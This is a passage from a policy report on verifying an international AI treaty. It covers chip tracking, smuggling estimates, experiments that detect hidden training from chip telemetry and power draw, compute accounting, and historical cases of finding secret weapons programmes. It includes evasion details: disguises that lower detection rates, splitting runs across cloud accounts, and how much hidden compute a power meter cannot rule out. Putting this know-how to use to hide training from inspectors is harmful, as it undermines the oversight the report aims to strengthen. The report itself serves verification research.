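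A covert project might also start from stolen weights or use distillation, which means training on the answers of a legally deployed model. AI Futures Project lists as open questions whether governments can establish early that theft is preventable and how to limit the gains from distillation. In the scenario, the treaty partners resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the weights.

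### Tracking chips from the factory

Smaller secret sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to become intractable as a treaty lowers the amount of unmonitored computing power it allows. Monitoring known chips is less affected, because inspectors can follow each chip individually, whatever the size of the building it is in.

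The factories are also much easier to find than the data centres. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. MIRI proposes that inspectors install cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production, check that the manufacturer disposes of defective parts, and then confirm that the finished chips arrive at declared data centres. Baker and colleagues propose also putting tamper-evident cameras in the data centres, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, to show that nobody has removed chips or interfered with the monitoring equipment.

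Tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made. For existing chips, investigators have to reconstruct past sales from customer records, which may be false or list only the first buyer. China also has its own chip industry. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and its leading chip is roughly comparable to an H100. That is a small share of the projected world total, but it equals the low end of the AI Futures Project's range. Inspectors could count those chips only if China let them into the factories.

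MIRI's staff are optimistic that such a system could find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows. The top of that range is a third of the AI Futures Project's median. The estimates differ partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that the state starts diverting chips a year in advance and that the world stock in 2029 is much larger than today's. MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips fail, though it knows of no good estimate of how long they last. One critic of Plan A suggests that most break after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for an eleven-year project unable to buy replacements.

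Spreading a training run over many sites weakens each site's signature but makes the run somewhat less efficient. According to Baker and colleagues, it also makes inspections for undeclared clusters less effective, but whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which track who has held each chip, could still work when the clusters are small. Custody checks can show that a chip is missing regardless of where it has been installed.

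MIRI's plan would also require anyone using monitored chips for a training run above 1e22 FLOP to report the run and submit the code, and inspectors would check that the code contained only approved methods. The threshold is about a fifty-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and sixteen H100s would reach it in about 18 days. The rule would stop a covert project from testing new methods at scale on declared chips, but could not affect chips outside the system. Based on the study of recent innovations, MIRI estimates that controls on chips alone would prevent only about a third of algorithmic progress. It acknowledges that many small-scale discoveries still need a large test before anyone can rely on them, so chip controls may have a greater effect than this.

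### What chip smuggling reveals

Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how chips escape control. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

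Epoch AI arrived at this figure from two directions. For the diversion side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists say smugglers removed from legitimate supply chains. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which two cases account for nearly 90%:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI counts them as about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
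- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only some 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The report then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The scaling assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, since a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. The report gives the upper end of the range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Its median estimate was 530,000.

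The resale estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers, some offering a few dozen chips and others thousands. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for their annual sales, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are close despite the rough inputs, but they are not independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Two other estimates are lower. The think tank CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, starting from that figure, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both fall within Epoch AI's margin of error for the corresponding period.

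The most relevant figure for the AI Futures Project's model, in which China has a year's head start, is the amount of computing power smuggled in a single year. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the world's stock at the end of that year. This exceeds the 1.4% at the top of the model's interval, and no one has shown that a state programme coordinated the private smugglers responsible. Plan A would have far stricter controls than the 2025 export rules, with inspectors in the factories and both governments formally committed. A secret project would also have to gather its share of the smuggled chips, which went to many buyers. Even so, the model's upper figure looks pessimistic only if enforcement improves a great deal before the deal begins.

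Even if all 660,000 smuggled chips were still working in 2029, they would make up only 0.3% of the projected 200 million, so a covert project would depend mostly on newer chips. The more lasting problem is that customer records, which Plan A relies on to trace chips outside the largest data centres, can be misleading. In the Supermicro case, the records led to a front company that prosecutors say could not have stored or used most of what it ordered. A separate $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still counts its chips among those diverted to China.

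### Who decides what a shortfall means

The AI Futures Project's estimate refers only to "unambiguous evidence", so a state that diverted a million chips without leaving any might still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence. Its rival would then know that something was wrong with the accounts, and would have to decide whether the cause was fraud, error or a covert project.

Nvidia's records leave 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors unaccounted for, but this does not establish that they are in China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were diverted. Investigations also take time. The public indictment came long after the US government put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company.

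A treaty would produce larger discrepancies. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, an error of 0.25% in the count is as large as the scenario's entire covert project. Estimates based on satellite images and company statements are far less accurate than that. Inspectors would need records of individual chips, and even then, chips that were broken, lost in shipping or registered twice could add up to an alarming discrepancy.

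One critic of Plan A argues that its weakest point is that every instrument in it ultimately relies on a person's judgement under great pressure. In several of the disasters described in an appendix to the scenario, he notes, the monitoring works but officials explain away the results. Incentives can deter deliberate cheating, but they don't stop an official from believing what suits him. A government that already expects its rival to cheat could make the opposite mistake and read a clerical error as proof. A more precise count would help only if it also showed where the missing chips had gone.

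### Whistleblowers and spies

Human sources, such as an engineer at a hidden site, could reveal what the site is for, which a chip count cannot show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of using such sources as high, with less than a year needed to prepare. That rating describes how soon governments could start, not how likely they would be to find a particular project.

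The number of people worth watching may be fairly small. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. One of its researchers makes a gut estimate that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate if the top 500 stopped this work. If that is roughly right, treaty auditors stationed in AI companies could check that the most important researchers were still doing permitted work. It would also be a warning sign if several dozen of them disappeared from public life.

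A critic who would rather dismantle the chip supply than adopt Plan A estimates a chance of over 70% that espionage would uncover a covert project. His estimate assumes that the great powers fear AI enough to destroy their own chip-making machines. He expects that discovery would lead to bombing, which would discourage anyone from trying. Another participant replied that two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit for AI capability, but each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The 70% figure is the critic's own judgement, and he cites no past cases to support it.

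AI may also change how well espionage works. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, so human sources will become more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers, who recruit and run agents, will operate, which could make human sources harder to reach.

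There may also be fewer potential sources. MIRI's reasoning about the top 500 researchers applies while people lead the research, and MIRI expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do that work. A covert project that used AI systems for most of its research would still need people to obtain chips, run the site and give orders, but many of them would not need to know what the project was building.

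## Tests of whether a monitored data centre is training a model

Once a government knows where a data centre is and is allowed to put instruments in it, inspectors still have to tell whether a training run is mixed in with the permitted work, which may include serving thousands of customers. Researchers tested several ways of doing this in 2026, but only on one to eight chips at a time or on simulated data.

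### Readings from the chips themselves

To adjust a model's weights, a chip has to work backwards through the model after computing each answer. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same text.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether this difference shows up in readings that Nvidia chips already report. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor was. None of these reveals a model's weights or data. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. The runs included 867 of training and 352 of inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency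 mining and video rendering. A program classified half-minute stretches of the readings, with a hit rate of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 3.06%.

That false alarm rate is high for continuous use. If it applied to every half-minute, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a real monitor would need several suspicious readings before raising an alarm. The tests also contained far more training than an honest site would. About 97% of the alarms in the tests were correct, but if only one half-minute in a hundred had been training, about a quarter would have been correct at the same error rates.

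Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 general ways and retrained the program after each of five rounds. The program averaged 92.2% against kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but its detection rate was only 43% to 87% when whoever designed the disguise had studied how the program worked. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, but this helps only if inspectors get examples before a rival uses the disguise to hide a real training run.

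Training spread over several chips was easier to find, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because a frontier run uses many thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari had no more than eight. A similar study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used one chip.

A more basic problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. The results hold only if hardware protections stop the operator from forging the readings, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these protections do not exist yet.

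### Meters outside the operator's control

Inspectors could avoid that problem by bringing their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 1,610 traces. Their program classified the work correctly 97% of the time, even for model families it had not been trained on. One kind of disguise cut the detection rate to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. The disguises they tried reduced the chip's training speed by 28% to 69%.

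Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but taught the program only what permitted work looks like, which was a small language model answering requests and an idle chip. The program flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work, it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle.

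One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. The rate it implies would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day at a site with 100,000 chips, and a rate a thousand times lower would still produce 270. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work, because a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can find some of these failures by running known training and checking whether the alarm sounds.

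One meter on the supply to a whole building would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a program to look for a regular dip in such a meter's readings. In a large training run, the chips all compute at once and then exchange results, about once a second, and they draw less power during the exchange. The timing of the dips drifts, so the program tracks it. The meter must take at least two readings a second. In simulations of undisguised training, the program detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

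There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. The study reduces this by combining the periods:

- Each period gets a p-value, which is the share of innocent periods that score at least as high.
- The program converts it into a factor, 1/(2√p), and multiplies the factors together as the day goes on.
- It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

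A suspicious period with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. An ordinary period with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71, so the total tends to fall when there is no large training run. If errors in different periods are independent, no more than 0.1% of sites without a large training run should ever trigger an alarm, however long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the program raised three alarms. The most effective disguise in the study escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in small experiments it nearly doubled the computation needed to train an equally good model.

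Combining periods removes only chance errors. A non-training job that repeats the same steps about once a second, as bulk processing with a finished model might, can look like training in every period, so its total will climb as it would for a real training run. How often this happens at working data centres is unknown because the study used only simulated power data. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves.

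### Runs split between cloud accounts

A developer might also divide a run among several cloud accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting limit, much as money launderers divide large deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies identify their customers and record three things about every job: its total computation, its speed, and the rate at which its machines exchange data. A job is classed as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. Software then adds up the computation of a customer's flagged jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total exceeds the limit, inspectors investigate further.

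One proposed threshold for single jobs is 1e24 operations, given a legal limit of 1e26. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 12 days, so plenty of ordinary jobs would reach it too.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiment, so their method has no hit rate or false alarm rate to compare with the others. They argue that a developer can disguise a training job by adding activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. They prefer extra false alarms to missed runs, and they expect the cost of inspections to be tolerable because few companies can afford frontier training. They acknowledge that the method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models on separate clusters that barely communicate.

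The proposal deals with a customer who deceives a cloud company, and it seems much weaker against a state. A government could order its cloud companies to keep false records that put the totals below the limit.

### Compute accounting

Inspectors could also check whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares all its work, and inspectors check the declarations by rerunning random parts of that work on a small cluster they trust. They then compare the declared total with what the site's chips could have done. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1e26 operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to 7e25, the remaining 3e25 could be idle time or undeclared training.

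A power meter ought to help, because idle chips draw less power. The trouble is that the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much this matters. Let h be the share of the site's capacity that the declared work uses, and suppose that each declared operation uses between r₁ and r₂ joules, while a hidden one uses at least r₃. The meter then cannot rule out hidden work equal to

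h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₃

of the site's capacity, plus an allowance for uncertainty about cooling and idle power. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which sets a separate limit. To take invented numbers, if the declared work uses half the capacity and costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units an operation, and hidden work costs at least 1.0, the formula gives 20%.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that hidden computation could reach 116% of declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is deliberately pessimistic, but the researchers also found a way to hide at least 41% in practice. A power meter alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computation took place. With the strictest set of additional checks, which include rerunning declared work under the same operating conditions,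 the worst case fell to 5.9%.

According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% is 590 chips, which is probably too small to matter for frontier training. At Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 5.9% is about 88,500 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, these could perform 3e26 operations, around 60% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The Colossus 2 calculation assumes that the 5.9% figure, which comes from A100s, also holds at a much larger and newer site, which nobody has tested.

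### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one of which includes compute accounting with meters. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle cover the whole problem, from false declarations to hidden sites, so the others could still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips that run only approved system software and log their work; suppliers that both sides trust; perhaps replacements for older chips | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
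| Network taps | Devices, vetted by both sides, that record data passing between chips; a trusted cluster to analyse it | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters or similar instruments; tamper-proof enclosures; a trusted cluster to rerun declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff willing to report, with protection and incentives | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
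| Interviews | Access to staff | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, cyber operations and intercepted communications | Already in use; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that the first three layers could still be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. The 2026 experiments have made progress on chip readings and power sensors, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on the idea of network taps. None of this work has yet produced a system that has run at a large data centre against an operator trying to cheat.

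### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Inspectors can check a sample of chips, rather than all of them, if each chip keeps a record of its work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design for this. At random moments, each chip would pause and store a fingerprint of whatever part of the model was in its memory. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to supply the records of a training run that could have produced it. Inspectors could use those records to determine how large the run was and whether it broke any rules. Shavit also proposed ways to check the records without revealing the model or its data.

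Suppose that a share q of the chips holds evidence of a violation. A random check misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one such chip is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the share of chips that hold evidence, is 1%, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one such chip, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If q falls to 0.1%, the same 300 checks succeed only 26% of the time. For a given number of checks, the chance of success depends on q and barely on the number of chips at the site.

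The more chips there are in the world, the smaller the share used by a training run of a given size, so inspectors must check more chips to find it. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 1e25 operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A 90% chance of finding that run within 30 days of its completion would require checking about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. A run the size of Grok 4's would require roughly a fiftieth as many checks.

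The formula depends on several assumptions that could fail:

- Inspectors must know about every chip, since they cannot pick one that nobody declared.
- They must choose chips independently. If all the evidence is in one of 100 equally large buildings and inspectors make their 300 checks in three of them, their chance of success is 3%, not 95%.
- Each check must recognise the evidence. If it does so only half the time, the chance falls to 78%.
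- The chips must keep honest records. Many older chips lack the necessary hardware, and Shavit would exempt some newer ones because their software cannot reliably tell training from work such as climate modelling.

Another limitation is that a fingerprint is incriminating only after the run has passed the legal limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice that limit. Inspectors might also not find the evidence until weeks after the run has finished, which may be too late for a government that fears what the model can do.

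### What happens to false alarms

Monitoring every job produces many more decisions than sampling does. If a group of data centres runs 10,000 jobs a day and the false alarm rate is 0.1% per job, inspectors should expect about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one job a day is a violation and the hit rate is 90%, only about 8% of the alarms are correct.

Follow-up inspections can change this greatly. Suppose each inspection confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the original test's.

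| Stage | False alarms remaining per day | Share of violations still detected | Share of remaining alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| After one inspection | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| After a second inspection | 0.025 | 73% | 97% |

Two rounds of inspection reduce the false alarms to about nine a year, but they also wrongly clear some real violations. If each inspection takes two people two days, checking ten alarms a day requires about 40 inspectors for the first round alone.

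The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If a bulk processing job resembles training in one power meter's readings, it will probably resemble training in another's, so a second inspection of the same kind would clear few of these false alarms. Inspectors would do better with a different kind of evidence, which they could get, for example, by rerunning part of the job on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks at that site, and only later demanding a temporary halt to use of the chips.

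### A rival that admits no monitors

All these tests need something from the operator or its cloud company, such as chip readings, records, space for a meter or access for inspectors. Observation from a distance is a poor substitute. The building's power meter must take two readings a second to detect the rhythm of training in the power use, but the NASA instrument that detected the exhaust at Colossus 2 scans once an hour.

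Refusing an inspection that a treaty requires is itself evidence, and Shavit compares it to a company refusing to cooperate with a financial audit. Without such a treaty, a refusal is much weaker evidence, because a government might keep foreign inspectors out of its best data centres simply to protect model weights and military secrets.

Of the six layers, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible for a state acting alone. They also say its effectiveness is unclear, and a hit rate measured on a monitored chip cannot show how effective it is.

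## How secret weapons programmes were found, missed and wrongly alleged

The best available evidence on how well national intelligence agencies can find what governments hide comes from nuclear and biological weapons programmes that were kept secret from rivals who were looking for them. Iraq is the most useful case because it includes three different outcomes in just over twenty years: a strike on a known reactor, a large programme that outsiders mostly missed, and a false accusation that led to an invasion.

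### Iraq, 1981 to 2003

France had sold Iraq the Osirak reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it, so nobody had to find it. The argument was about what Iraq meant to do with it. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel proposed to Iran in 1977 that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear sites. Iranian jets did minor damage to the reactor in September 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

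People still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down. It deprived the country of a possible source of plutonium, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the weapons effort was drifting before the raid and became determined and secret after it. Critics also doubt that Iraq could have made much plutonium at Osirak with French technicians and international inspectors present. The answer depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, which cannot be established from archives. There is less doubt that Iraq's effort moved from a publicly known reactor to enrichment sites that hardly any outsiders knew about.

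Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Iraq's enrichment programme relied mainly on large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and dropped as inefficient, so few Western analysts were looking for it. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty, according to a survey commissioned by the US Air Force. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood, close to the buildings that IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

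The enrichment programme came to light after Iraq lost the war and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers. A defector also told American officials about it. Fuhrmann notes that some facilities had escaped the bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. American cruise missiles hit one surviving enrichment plant, at Zaafaraniyah, in January 1993.

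Ten years later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 the agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. A claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence handled and American agencies had not questioned themselves.

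UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

A presidential commission found in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons, partly because of their earlier failure to detect its weapons work. Analysts knew that Iraq had fooled them before 1991, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, said after fleeing to Jordan in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Officials made much use of what he revealed about past work, but much less of this statement. Webster's remark that China would hide any sign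 of AI computing at Beijing Military City could likewise lead analysts to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

### Syria, Iran and the Soviet Union

In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. The building around the reactor disguised its shape. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but did not know its purpose. In early 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, which showed a reactor much like the North Korean one at Yongbyon. After that, US intelligence had high confidence that the building held a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium.

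Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. Fuhrmann recounts that President Bush believed the air force could do so easily but expected a severe reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, before it started operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. IAEA inspectors who visited the following year still found particles of processed uranium.

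Iran started secret enrichment research in the mid-1980s. In August 2002 an exile group publicly revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, though Western agencies probably knew of it already. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. American officials said they had been watching the site for some time.

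By 2025 the locations of Iran's main nuclear plants were known, but their purpose was uncertain. In March US intelligence assessed that Iran was not building a weapon, although it had enriched uranium well beyond the needs of power reactors. Israel attacked in June, and nine days later the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The strikes damaged the plants but also ended much of the monitoring, and in the following months inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

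The largest deception concerned the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system, and then greatly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and described a programme employing tens of thousands of people.

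Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately and obtained visits to some of the institutes. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then, American satellites and intercepts had supported suspicions of a programme for well over a decade without establishing its size.

### How long the secrets lasted

The table gives rough dates for five projects.

| Project | Secret work began | Exposed | Years | Main source |
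|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the treaty | about 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |
| Iraqi enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a lost war; defector |
| Iranian enrichment | about 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Exile group, in public |
| Syrian reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |

These intervals are approximate, because a foreign agency may know about a site years before anyone announces it, and because the starting dates depend on what counts as a start. Iran's programme in 1985, for example, was a small research effort, far smaller than Natanz. But even the shortest interval would be long enough to build a large data centre and complete several 100-day training runs in it.

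Most of these discoveries involved human sources, often volunteers whom no agency could have planned on. Human sources also exposed the Manhattan Project, the most closely guarded programme of the Second World War. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of its technical material to the Soviet Union. Ted Hall, a physicist on the project, approached the Soviets at 19. American counterintelligence had trouble keeping such people out because the project needed their talent. A covert AI project that depends on a few hundred outstanding researchers would have a similar problem.

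The Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation. The claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories had no comparable check. A defector may be able to explain what a building is for, but may also make up the explanation, so a single human source is a poor basis for raising an alarm.

### Why the known cases give a biased hit rate

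*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) lists four clear clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991: Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, Iran's undeclared facilities, Syria's reactor and North Korea's restarted programme. This list cannot show how often secret programmes are detected, because it leaves out any that nobody found. If states had started five such programmes, the detection rate would be 80%, but if they had started ten, it would be 40%.

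Cases that came to light for reasons unrelated to detection are better evidence. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors gained access to its sites and found how much the agencies had missed. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Foreign governments had long suspected a programme there. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a test and, Fuhrmann writes, asked the United States to help attack a key plant. But outsiders did not know the number of bombs until the government disclosed it. There are too few such cases to calculate a rate from them.

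Another bias works in the opposite direction, because states that expect to be caught may never start a secret programme. Allison and Herzog describe how a government facing good detection can "hedge" by building up civilian nuclear skills within the law and putting off any decision about a bomb. The secret programmes that do exist therefore come disproportionately from governments that thought they could hide them, so a hit rate based on those programmes would understate how much detection achieves. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other.

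False alarms are even harder to count, because agencies rarely publish suspicions that they investigate and drop. The one about Iraq is famous because it preceded a war. Another public case is Kumchang-ri in North Korea, where American intelligence suspected in 1998 that a large underground excavation would house a nuclear facility. As at Beijing Military City, the evidence was the excavation itself. The United States negotiated access, and in May 1999 its inspectors found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. The visit resolved the suspicion within a year, but the United States had leverage because North Korea wanted food aid.

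### When states attacked

Attacks on weapons programmes are better documented than efforts to conceal them. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The data cover wartime bombing as well as surprise attacks in peacetime. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the project began after Israel's raid on Syria.

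Fuhrmann, writing before the strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states had targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes. He describes only two as surprise attacks in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on a site in Syria, and only the Syrian site was secret. Bushehr, the Iranian power plant that Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s, was also public. There are therefore very few examples of a state finding a hidden project in peacetime and destroying it.

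States have also planned or considered attacks on nuclear programmes and then held back. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had acquired the bomb.

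Fuhrmann and Kreps find that fear of what a rival would do with nuclear weapons makes an attack more likely, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. The second finding is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann himself reports that military costs helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India feared condemnation if it attacked Kahuta. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that states only considered, since costs might stop a government from carrying out an attack but do little to stop it from planning one.

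The chance of a successful attack also depends on the number of targets. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one facility. Fuhrmann listed six that an attacker would probably have to destroy in Iran, and thought success there much less likely. Even a single critical facility can be hard to destroy. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but delayed production by only a few months.

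Some governments have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a rival from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a dataset of these cases. At least four countries have targeted scientists in this way, across nine national nuclear programmes.

### Telling military from civilian use

If strikes are risky and intelligence is unreliable, rivals might prefer to negotiate inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation of why states accept inspections for some technologies and refuse them for others. Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so having one explains little about which inspections states will accept. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask two more specific questions.

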